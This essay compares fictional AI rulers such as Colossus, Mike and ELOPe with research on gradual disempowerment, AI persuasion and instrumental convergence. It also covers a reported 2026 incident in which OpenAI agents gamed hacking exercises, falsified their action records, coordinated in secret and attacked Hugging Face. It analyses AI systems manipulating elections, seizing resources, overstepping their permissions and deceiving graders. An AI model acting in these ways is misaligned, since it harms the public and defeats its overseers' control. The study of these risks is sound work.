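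Dill's colleagues charge him with treason for keeping the information from Vulcan 3, although he was the only man restraining it. Unity's officials have come to see the computer as the authority to which they owe the truth. The meeting ends in a fight in which Dill dies.

Of the four machine rulers, only Vulcan 3 falls to its human opponents. Some of the directors change sides, and one, William Barris, joins the leader of the Healers in an attack that destroys the computer. The rebels had long fought Unity without success, and they win only after the officials around Vulcan 3 fall out with one another. Ironically, Vulcan 2 had founded the Healers because it feared that Vulcan 3 would replace it.

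### Colossus, decision by decision

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) is the most useful of the four for studying how people lose control, because the loss happens quickly and in distinct steps. At almost every step, somebody could have chosen differently. The film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) follows the same outline with some changes.

**The President gives up the override.** Colossus is a computer deep inside the Rocky Mountains that commands the nuclear weapons of the United States of North America. Charles Forbin, the scientist in charge, doubts that a machine should have absolute military power, but the President is glad to be rid of the burden and makes the handover irreversible. His reasoning is defensible. A nuclear deterrent works only if the enemy expects retaliation, and a machine that nobody can frighten, bribe or switch off makes retaliation look certain. Spies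 and saboteurs could also target an off switch.

Every protection against the enemy also protects Colossus against its owners. If the President had kept an override, even a slow one that needed several officials to agree, he could have shut Colossus down at the first sign of trouble, though the deterrent would have been slightly less convincing. He could also have let Colossus watch for attacks and left the launching to people.

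Soon after the announcement, Colossus reports, without having been asked to look, that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, which turns out to be called Guardian. Forbin realises that his computer has more initiative than he designed into it. A careful engineer who saw this in a test would normally stop and find out why, but Colossus is already in operation and Forbin's team has no means of stopping it. A year's trial with dummy warheads might have revealed the same initiative while it was still harmless.

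Colossus and Guardian each ask for a direct connection to the other. Forbin thinks the request fits Colossus's defensive mission, and in the film the President also hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do. Both governments allow the link. The computers begin with simple mathematics and are soon exchanging theories that no human can follow.

The link between the two machines was probably the last valuable thing the humans could have withheld. Until it opened, the machines worked for rival countries, and each country's missiles were some protection against the other's computer. Afterwards the machines could act together. The governments could have insisted on a connection slow enough for people to read the messages, and cut it at the first one they did not understand. Colossus might still have threatened them, but it would have had no ally.

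Each government fears that its computer is giving away secrets, so they agree to cut the link between the machines. The computers demand that it be restored. When the leaders refuse, Colossus launches a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian launches one at Texas, and neither will shoot the missiles down until the link is open again. The leaders give in and the computers destroy the missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

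If the leaders had refused again, they would have lost both targets and then, presumably, others. The machines have the stronger bargaining position because they do not mind losing cities and the leaders do. In the film, both governments then lie to the public, one blaming a failed test and the other a meteorite. The truth might have caused panic, but the lie meant that very few people could think about the problem while there was still some time to solve it.

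Forbin and Kupri, the scientist who created Guardian, plan to secretly disable the warheads during routine maintenance. Soviet agents kill Kupri on the machines' orders. Colossus has no body, so it depends on people who obey it because they fear something worse. If the agents had refused, the machines could have launched a missile, as they threaten to do in the film. Forbin, whom Colossus watches constantly, pretends to have an affair with a colleague so that they can exchange messages in private.

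Colossus tells the world that it has taken control and orders Forbin to build a more powerful computer on the Isle of Wight, whose inhabitants must leave. Then it detects the sabotage, sets off the altered warhead in its silo, and destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile. The conspirators needed to make every warhead harmless before Colossus noticed that any had been altered, and they had no safe way to find out whether it could tell. They might also have used Colossus's need for people to build its successor, much as Samuel Butler's machines needed people to feed and repair them. If the workers on the Isle of Wight had gone on strike, Colossus could not have replaced any it killed, though it could still have killed anybody else.

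Colossus promises Forbin that he will come to love it. Forbin answers "Never!", and the novel ends with the word "Never?"

Early in the story, resisting Colossus would mean accepting a slightly weaker deterrent, but later it means losing a city. That pattern is believable and does not depend on anything peculiar to Colossus. The hopelessness of the later chapters is less convincing as a forecast, because Jones makes his machine perfectly reliable. It never misreads a sensor or needs a spare part that only a hostile engineer can supply.

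Few people saw the film when it came out, and it earned about $309,000 in the American cinemas that *Variety* tracked. The computer company Control Data Corporation reportedly lent the producers $4.8 million worth of equipment in return for having its name on screen. If so, the company apparently did not worry that a film about a computer enslaving mankind would put customers off.

### What nuclear states have promised

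Several governments have promised not to do what Jones's President does. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of the same year contains a similar commitment. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not joined the 2022 statement.

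The Lima statement covers the decision to launch, so a president who gave that decision to a computer would plainly break it. But it does not mention the information on which the decision rests. A leader with ten minutes to respond to a warning may have little choice except to believe the warning system, and the human in control could then be doing little more than confirming a machine's conclusion. The 2022 promise is better on this point because it also covers informing the decision, though governments could still disagree about which actions are critical.

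None of these promises has an expiry date, so they stand until somebody withdraws them. But they are political statements rather than treaties, they include no inspections, and the Americans who made them served in an administration that has left office. A law is harder to drop, and in December 2024 Congress wrote into the annual defence act that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. That remains American policy unless Congress changes it, although a statement of policy is weaker than a ban on a particular kind of system.

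Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea did not join either of the international statements. Russia also inherited Perimeter, the real system most like Colossus, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. By the accounts of people who worked on it, the designers considered making it fully automatic, the choice Jones's President makes with Colossus, but the final version left the last step to a small crew of officers in a bunker.

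### Losing control without a Colossus

Most researchers who worry about an AI takeover have imagined a fairly sudden one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if AI improves only step by step and no AI system ever plots to seize power.

The argument starts with the present, when economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to. People keep these systems serving them partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. They also have a less obvious influence because the systems cannot run without them. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and has the money to pay for it because somebody else needs the buyer's work. Labour has received around 60 per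 cent of American national income for over a century.

In the next stage, machines replace people. A firm that insists on human oversight will lose business to one that lets faster, cheaper AI systems decide. Employers must pay taxes on human workers and follow safety rules for them, but have few equivalent obligations for AI systems. People may also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which makes them easier to replace. As wages shrink, consumers lose power. Underhill goes through most of this in two days, losing his staff, credit and customers to a competitor he cannot match.

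The damage then spreads from one system to another, and each weakness makes the others harder to repair. People might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing them will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI systems may also be better than people at pursuing whatever these institutions already reward, including things that harm people.

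Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could end. In "relative disempowerment", people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have little influence over the economy. Asimov's world of 2052 roughly fits this description. In "absolute disempowerment", people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems outbid them or use these resources more efficiently. Kulveit and colleagues consider human extinction a plausible result.

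Making each AI system obedient would not be enough, since every one of them could be doing exactly what its owner asked. There would also be no single machine to switch off. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies this kind of danger as unintentional and caused by many agents. Much of the remedy it proposes is to manage how society adopts AI and make sure that people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

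The argument is stronger on why firms would replace people than on why governments would then abandon them. Norway earns a lot from oil and has remained a democracy, so a state with another source of income does not automatically stop listening to its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens as soldiers, police and civil servants. The main disagreement is over whether AI could replace them in those jobs too, and whether democratic habits would survive if it did.

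In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection, accusing Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. He makes the same charge against the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has a similar scenario of slowly accumulating harms. In these scenarios, he argues, feedback loops only make matters worse, and societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, quarrelled over them and organised against them. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door, which people then decide whether to walk through.

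The criticism is fair about the missing conflict, but it is too strong if it means that Kulveit and colleagues forgot about resistance. They ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer that people might not, because the pressures on each part of society spill over into the others. The outcome depends on whether opposition can grow faster than the dependence that weakens it. Jedlička's historical comparisons cannot settle this, and he offers them as aids to thought rather than predictions. One mechanism he lists, lock-in, would help the machines because it makes early choices too hard to reverse.

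The four stories support Jedlička's expectation that people will resist. Asimov's industrialists, Williamson's Sledge, Dick's Healers and Jones's Forbin all do. But three of the four attempts fail, and Dick's rebels succeed partly because they have a single computer to attack. Opponents of gradual disempowerment would instead have to argue with employers, customers and voters who each have a sensible reason for using AI.

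Jedlička also thinks the worst upheaval could come before advanced AI does, because people will act on what they expect it to do. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe the bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. But if enough people expected to lose control in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, they might prevent it by demanding limits while they still had votes and wages to bargain with.

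## Machines that rule through hidden influence

People can demand limits only on a machine they know about, and in stories of hidden influence they usually find out too late.

The machine usually begins with access to communications, because somebody has given it a routine job such as running the telephones or improving the email. The same networks carry secrets and money, so it soon has both. It still needs people to act for it, so it pays them, blackmails them, or sends them orders that seem to come from someone else. Eventually somebody asks who is in charge, and the machine invents a person or company to fill that role. Some writers skip or reorder steps, but the machine must always be able to get people to do what it wants, mostly with words. Novelists could only guess how good a machine would be at this, but researchers have now measured part of it.

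### The chairman who did not exist

In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the Moon in 2075 is a penal colony of three million people, most of them freed convicts, exiles or their descendants. The Lunar Authority, which runs the colony for Earth, lets one computer manage almost everything because one is cheaper than several. Mannie, who repairs the computer and calls it Mike, knows that it has become conscious, but the Authority does not.

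Mannie introduces Mike to Wyoming Knott, a political agitator, and to Professor Bernardo de la Paz, an old revolutionary. Mike calculates that if the Moon keeps exporting grain to Earth, it will have food riots in seven years and cannibalism in nine. He gives a revolution one chance in seven of succeeding, and the three humans decide to try. They organise in secret cells while Mike protects their telephone calls and keeps their records. The movement needs a chairman who appears human, so Mike poses as a man named Adam Selene. According to SuperSummary's *The Moon is a Harsh Mistress*, he creates a video image of Adam to show the public after the rebels overthrow the Authority. He also impersonates the Warden, the Authority's governor, so that Earth will not find out too soon that it has lost the Moon.

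The Moon holds its first election while Mannie and the Professor are on Earth, arguing for independence. According to Daily Kos, the Professor and "Adam" have prepared for it. Their favoured candidates get a head start on their petitions, and Adam, officially neutral, quietly lets people know whom he prefers. People vote at banks and a computer counts the votes. Mannie, Wyoming, the Professor and most of their supporters win. When Mannie hears how it was done, he says "a light came on in my skull" and decides to question Wyoming.

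Heinlein only hints in this passage that Mike fixed the result, but Shmoop's *The Moon is a Harsh Mistress Theme of Manipulation* lists voter fraud among the heroes' methods, along with propaganda and money laundering. The Professor is not troubled. He explains that people once believed God chose their kings, so the problem was to make sure that God chose the right one. "In this age the myth is 'the will of the people'", and he sees little difference. Mike may have helped to choose the government by changing the count, but even if he did not, people voted on the advice of a man who did not exist.

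Solomon does something similar in *Artificial Wisdom*, where it is a crime that the hero has to uncover. Readers forgive Mike partly because his friend Mannie tells the story. In the BingeBooks excerpt from *The Moon is a Harsh Mistress*, Mannie introduces him as a practical joker who once issued a janitor a pay cheque for more than ten thousand trillion dollars, and calls him "a great big overgrown lovable kid". *A self-aware computer and a revolution on the moon* (2010), an essay published by Reactor, lists Mike among the things its author has always loved about the book, even after going off it for years. Mike's opponents also make him look better. Nobody elected the Warden, and the Authority later proposes to turn the colonists into indentured farmers, so Mike is cheating a dictatorship as well as the voters.

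The forecast of famine is a weaker excuse than it seems, because nobody else can check Mike's calculations. The Professor already believed that the exports would ruin the Moon, but the dates and the prediction of cannibalism come from Mike. Tully likewise cannot check the simulations of drowned cities that Solomon shows him. Mike's later conduct is reassuring, since Adam Selene "dies" a hero and never asks for more power, but the voters could not have known this would happen.

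The critic and novelist Algis Budrys suspected that Mike was manipulating the humans to improve his own situation, which would explain why Mike stops talking to them once the revolution succeeds. The usual reading is that Earth's bombardment destroyed his consciousness. Budrys's theory is hard to rule out because Mannie depends on Mike for so much of what he knows. In 1968 Budrys complained that every reviewer, himself included, had failed to say the computer was the protagonist. He later wrote *Michaelmas*, about another hidden machine.

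But Mike has less power than Colossus. When the bombardment cuts him off, Mannie aims the Moon's catapult by hand and keeps launching rocks at Earth until its governments give in. The rebel leaders could carry on without Mike, although they had never tried to overrule him.

The novel won the Hugo Award, which science-fiction fans vote on, so presumably many readers liked Mike. The book suggests that people may judge a secret ruler largely by whether they like it and share its cause, and think much less about whether they could remove it. However, readers who enjoy a trick in a novel might not approve of it in a real election.

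### An email program with a budget problem

William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* (2011) is about a program with no political aims and possibly no consciousness. The program, ELOPe (Email Language Optimization Project), belongs to Avogadro, an internet company much like Google. It suggests wording that will make an email more persuasive, based on how the recipient has responded to other people's messages. According to the review on Fourmilab, in the pilot test it works even on project members who know it has improved the text.

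ELOPe also uses so much computing power that an executive threatens to remove it from the company's servers. David Ryan, the lead developer, sees no way to make it run faster. He could save it by persuading the right people to give him more servers, and ELOPe is very good at persuasion. In one night he gives it access to all of Avogadro's internal email and lets it secretly rewrite messages to defend and advance the project. ELOPe soon has 5,000 servers from other divisions.

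Employees who look too closely at the project are locked out of their accounts. Howitt (2019) recounts in *Cyber Canon Book Review* how ELOPe persuades developers to connect it to more systems, posts robots to guard its computers, and writes fake press releases that manipulate other companies and even countries. It also brings in more revenue, which presumably makes executives less curious. Howitt, who reviewed the novel for a cybersecurity company's blog, was most interested in how little effort it took to fool people. ELOPe uses tricks that most security professionals have already seen human attackers use.

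The novel is a good example of a machine seeking power without ambition, but only a partial example of instrumental convergence, because Ryan tells ELOPe to protect the project. The guards and the press releases are better examples of it, since nobody asked for them. Ryan would have been satisfied with the extra servers, but his instruction didn't specify when ELOPe could consider the project safe and stop.

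ELOPe rarely needs to change anyone's deeper beliefs. A manager who approves a server transfer only has to believe that a colleague made a reasonable request. Most of the novel's plausibility comes from this, since large organisations depend on messages that nobody has time to verify.

Gene Keyes, an employee who distrusts computers, discovers the scheme because he prints everything out. "Paper doesn't change", he says, and when he compares his printouts he finds repeated discrepancies. A single copy outside the network can expose a hidden ruler that works by altering records.

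### Offers made to order

Wintermute, an AI in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), recruits people by finding out what they want. The wealthy Tessier-Ashpool family designed it as half of a larger mind and gave it a need to merge with the other half, Neuromancer. The law forbids the merger, and Wintermute needs people to break into the family's home in orbit and make Lady 3Jane Tessier-Ashpool say a password.

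Wintermute chooses Case, among others, a hacker who can no longer connect to cyberspace because a former employer damaged his nervous system to punish him for stealing. A man called Armitage offers to have the damage repaired. Case accepts, then learns that Armitage has also had a slow poison put in his body and will neutralise it only if he finishes the job. Armitage is another of Wintermute's recruits, formerly Colonel Willis Corto. Corto broke down after his superiors sent him on a mission they knew would probably fail, and Wintermute built a new personality on what was left of him.

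Case does not need to believe anything false to accept this offer. He gets something he badly wants and could get from hardly anyone else, and the poison keeps him from leaving. To recruit him, Wintermute needs money and good information about him, but not unusual eloquence. Even the much simpler program in *Daemon* can recruit people this way.

In Gibson's novel, manipulation sometimes fails. Armitage's artificial personality collapses in the middle of the operation, and Wintermute kills him. Another recruit, Peter Riviera, changes sides. Neuromancer offers Case a life inside a simulation with his murdered girlfriend, and he turns it down. Lady 3Jane sides with the recruits after Case, a human, describes a beach he saw in the simulation, which she recognises from her mother's past.

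The two AIs merge, and the new mind spreads through all of cyberspace. It tells Case it has found a transmission from another star system, and Case goes back to hacking. Wintermute wanted to be whole, and the merged mind apparently has no interest in governing anyone.

### What the experiments measured

*Artificial Influence* (2023) listed several reasons why AI might become more persuasive than people. An AI system can draft many replies and send the best one, it never gets tired, and it can play any role, as Mike does when he poses as Adam Selene to the colonists and the Warden to Earth. These were reasons to expect an advantage, but two large studies published in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025 gave a better idea of its size.

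The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), mainly examined what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. Its three experiments involved 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. These are relative gains, so a 51 per cent increase would turn a shift of ten points into one of about fifteen. Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a larger model probably mattered less.

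This makes ELOPe less plausible, since its special skill is tailoring messages to their recipients. The persuasive chatbots instead produced a lot of information quickly, some of it wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in their *Nature* study *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in an upcoming election. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election, and about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved supporters of the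 opposing candidate by about ten points. These effects are larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements. The participants knew that the chatbots would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so their effect did not depend on secrecy.

Neither result showed whether a chatbot could beat a skilled human. To find out, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results.

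In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debating champions, and the best performers could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
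|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 or 14 points, depending on which experiments one combines. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped to choose the issues and had spent about eight paid hours on research. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved slightly, but possibly by chance. Among participants who began by opposing the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

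The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed and volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were barely more likely to suspect dishonesty when a larger share of what they read was false.

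The AI also persuaded people to give money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The AI's lead is impressive, but giving up a few pence of a bonus is a much smaller sacrifice than risking one's life, which Wintermute asks its recruits to do.

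These results support part of what the novelists assumed, that a machine can be more persuasive than the best humans available, at least in writing. But about half of the people who opposed a policy still did not support it after a conversation with the AI, so a machine that needed a particular person's consent could easily fail.

### How far the effects would carry

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. In the *Nature* experiments, Lin and colleagues still found roughly a third of the effect after more than a month.

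Two points could decide a close election, and the effect would be much larger if a campaign waited until the last week. A machine might also talk to the same voters repeatedly, but nobody yet knows whether that would preserve the effect, add to it, or just annoy people.

It is also unclear how many people would listen. The political conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid volunteers. If one voter in ten sat through such a conversation, a 13-point shift among those voters would move the electorate's average by only 1.3 points, and by about 0.2 points after most of the effect had faded. However, hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and political campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. People might also learn to ignore arguments they know come from AI, but so far researchers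 have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

A machine that hides behind trusted people might be more persuasive than the chatbots in the experiments. The participants were talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. ELOPe changes emails that people believe their colleagues wrote. No chatbot in these studies impersonated a participant's boss, forged a document or threatened anyone, so the results may understate what a dishonest machine could do. They could also overstate it, because a manager who lost 5,000 servers would have much more reason to check a claim than a survey volunteer.

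The experiments also had each participant talk to one persuader at a time, with nobody arguing the other side. In a real campaign, voters hear from rival parties, journalists and friends, and both sides can use AI. The effects might then largely cancel out, unless one side has a much better model or reaches more people. Mike avoids opposing arguments because he runs the Moon's telephones, and ELOPe avoids them because it can rewrite the replies.

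Equal access to AI would not necessarily make the contest fair, either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company supplying persuasive AI to both sides could decide which positions its models will argue for. They have in mind companies run by people, but if the model had goals of its own, as Mike may have, two opposing campaigns could be relying on the same hidden persuader.

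## The conventions of the thriller, and how they compare with AI research

Thriller readers need someone to fear and someone to follow, and they expect an ending. A machine that advised both sides in every election without anyone ever finding out about it would be alarming, but it would make a poor thriller. Novelists therefore tend to give the machine a name, a voice and a recognisable motive, and they write a scene in which it explains itself. Usually one person finds out the truth, the machine has a weakness that lets humans win, and readers see it take over.

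These are narrative conventions, features that recur across stories because the genre needs them. A convention can still be accurate, and comparing it with research and with what AI systems have done shows whether it is. An unusually well-documented case has been available for comparison since the summer of 2026.

### One machine or twelve hundred

Colossus, Solomon, Mike and Wintermute are each a single character with a name and a way of talking. Such a character can bargain, threaten and lose an argument, and readers can like or hate it.

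In early July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. An agent is an AI model that can carry out a long series of actions on a computer without a person approving each one. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they did instead. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

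Roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises were impossible by mistake. Agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and one of them found a place where it could leave messages for the others. About 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the exercises. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, which led them to believe that a scoring program would check their methods. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check methods, so the answers they already had would have passed.

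The agents' organization contradicts the convention of the single villain. Nobody had put any agent in charge, but leaders emerged. One agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, and while it was active it handed out about a tenth of all the assignments. Others directed the attack. The agents invented signals for holding, stopping and vetoing one another's plans, and they sometimes quarrelled. When the rebels in *Vulcan's Hammer* destroy one computer, its rule ends, whereas an agent here that was running out of time could pass its work to another.

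The convention of one mind behind many screens is less wrong than one would expect from the number of agents, because it gets the agreement among them right. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Dwarkesh Patel argued in his interview with Cotra, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, that copies with the same training and instructions are "like one guy, really", so if one joins a conspiracy the others probably will too. At the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board took part.

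### Power as a means

The computer in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" tortures people because it hates them. Colossus believes that it can run the world better than people do. Human motives like these let readers guess what the villain will do next and give them something to condemn. But Eden (2016) found in *The Singularity Controversy* that nearly all serious accounts of dangerous AI reject the idea of a malevolent machine and focus on the danger of an indifferent one.

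An indifferent machine might still seek power because of instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made the argument in 2008 with the example of a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers took special precautions, he thought, it would resist being turned off and try to break into other computers, simply because it wanted to play better chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in 2012. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out what someone has to believe to get from there to a catastrophe:

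1. The machine is an agent. It has goals in the outside world and does whatever it thinks will best achieve them.
2. Some means help with almost any goal. A machine can do little for its goal after someone switches it off or gives it a different one. Money, information and better reasoning are useful for most purposes too, and all of these are forms of power or ways to get it.
3. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. A machine could be brilliant at planning and care nothing for human welfare.
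4. Before they release the machine, its makers cannot be very confident that they have trained the tendency to seek power out of it.
5. A machine far more capable than people that values power as a means could be catastrophic. It might take control away from people, use that control for a goal that ruins them, or kill them so that they cannot interfere.

A machine could seek political power without any wish to rule. Suppose a government tells a very capable machine to finish a railway as quickly as possible. Landowners can delay the railway, a minister can cancel it, and voters can replace the minister. Influence over the planning office would help the machine, and influence over the ministry and the next election would help more. It could end up running the country even though its only goal was to finish the railway.

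A simple calculation shows why ignorance about a machine's goals is not reassuring. Suppose switching it off leads to one outcome, and leaving it on lets it choose between two others. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it has a two in three chance of preferring to stay on. If staying on leaves 99 outcomes open, the chance is 99 in 100. Alexander Turner and colleagues published similar but much more general results in 2021.

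The calculation also shows a weakness in the argument, because developers do not choose goals at random but train a machine towards goals they want. A machine whose goal was to obey its operators would let them switch it off. Tarsney adds that it is often impossible to rank a machine's options by how much power they bring without knowing its goals, since a television network is worth more than a power station to some agents and less to others. He concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may not predict much, except for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Thrillers about machine rulers depict such agents. Solomon's office and Colossus's missiles would help with almost any goal.

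Other philosophers dispute what follows from the second premise. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that an agent with randomly selected desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires, but Tarsney notes that Gallow does not include seeking power among these tendencies. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by contrast, argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues that the danger cannot lie in the space of possible plans alone, because it depends on how a machine chooses among them.

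Thorstad (2026) makes the most damaging objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Bostrom argues that because power would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent will probably pursue it. Thorstad replies that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even an agent that does pursue power may want only a little, just as most people want a salary. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that many machines would go as far as permanently disempowering humanity to gain power, and Thorstad thinks nobody has shown this.

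A defender can answer that Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has scruples, and that premises three and four give reasons to think a machine might not have them. This is a fair reply, but the argument then depends mostly on how likely developers are to build a capable machine whose scruples are too weak, rather than on instrumental convergence. Thorstad is fairly optimistic on this point. The known training failures are mostly small and involve simple systems. One agent was rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes it could see that needed water, so it put a bucket over its head. Language models understand instructions much better than that. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer that had to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

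The attack on Hugging Face, a month after Thorstad's paper, counts against this last point. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents often recognised the attack as outside the task and sometimes asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that it had no permission to attack outside computers and went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

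The agents' reasons also looked much like instrumental convergence. The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring program or access to it, and 66 as showing a broader interest in acquiring shared infrastructure or login credentials. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. On Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra said that the agents often had no specific plan for using what they gained and saw it as a general capability that might help "the collective", their name for themselves.

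Some of this may have been habit rather than reasoning about how to gain power. Cotra said that, according to OpenAI, some training runs had rewarded agents for breaking out of their enclosures. She doubts that habit explains everything, because the agents could not have rehearsed the whole operation in training. Even on her reading, they were trying to pass a test. What they did would be a serious crime for a person, so Thorstad's bank is no longer a safe comparison, but they showed no sign of trying to govern anyone. According to Cotra, they barely thought about humans, which is how Eden's indifferent machine would behave.

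### The confession

A villain explains itself because readers have to learn what happened, and the villain may be the only character who knows. Solomon tells Marcus Tully about its murders and forgeries before the election, when Tully could still publish the story. Solomon wins him over, but a real conspirator would seldom take that risk. Thorstad remarks that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain nothing by telling people. Asimov's Machine, which says that its errors cannot be explained, is more believable.

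The agents in July did not confess to anyone, but like other current models they wrote out their reasoning as they worked, which a novelist might have thought too convenient. Wijk and colleagues obtained about 1,300 records that included this reasoning. In it, the agents discussed their cheating quite openly. They were not addressing the public or trying to justify themselves, so their reasoning is probably better evidence than a villain's speech would be.

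The records are not perfect evidence, because the agents learned to falsify the records of their actions and did so in at least 96 of them. The falsifications the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, meant to deceive the scoring program rather than people. The agents did not seem to try to alter their written reasoning, but a later system that expected humans to read its reasoning might be more careful.

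### The investigator

Tully investigates Solomon more or less alone, and in *Avogadro Corp* Gene Keyes finds the discrepancies by comparing his printouts. A lone investigator gives readers one person to follow and lets the author turn a political question into a personal decision, such as whether to publish.

Persistent individuals mattered in the real case too, since only three people wrote the independent report. But they could not have worked like Tully, who relies on an anonymous source and his own courage. They needed OpenAI's permission to enter its offices, see its records, and talk with nine of its researchers. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details. They spent six days there over three visits and used around $400,000 worth of AI computing.

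They needed the AI because many of the records ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they say they cannot rule it out. They had nothing like Keyes's printouts to rely on, so much of their account depends on what the model reported.

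The facts also emerged in stages, and the first account was wrong. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* had reported, like others, that the agents' aim was to get the answers to the test. The investigators began with about 80 records and did not understand how large and organised the agents' projects had been until their third visit. They did not establish how training had produced the behaviour, which was outside their assignment. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that an investigation that also covered causes could take weeks or months.

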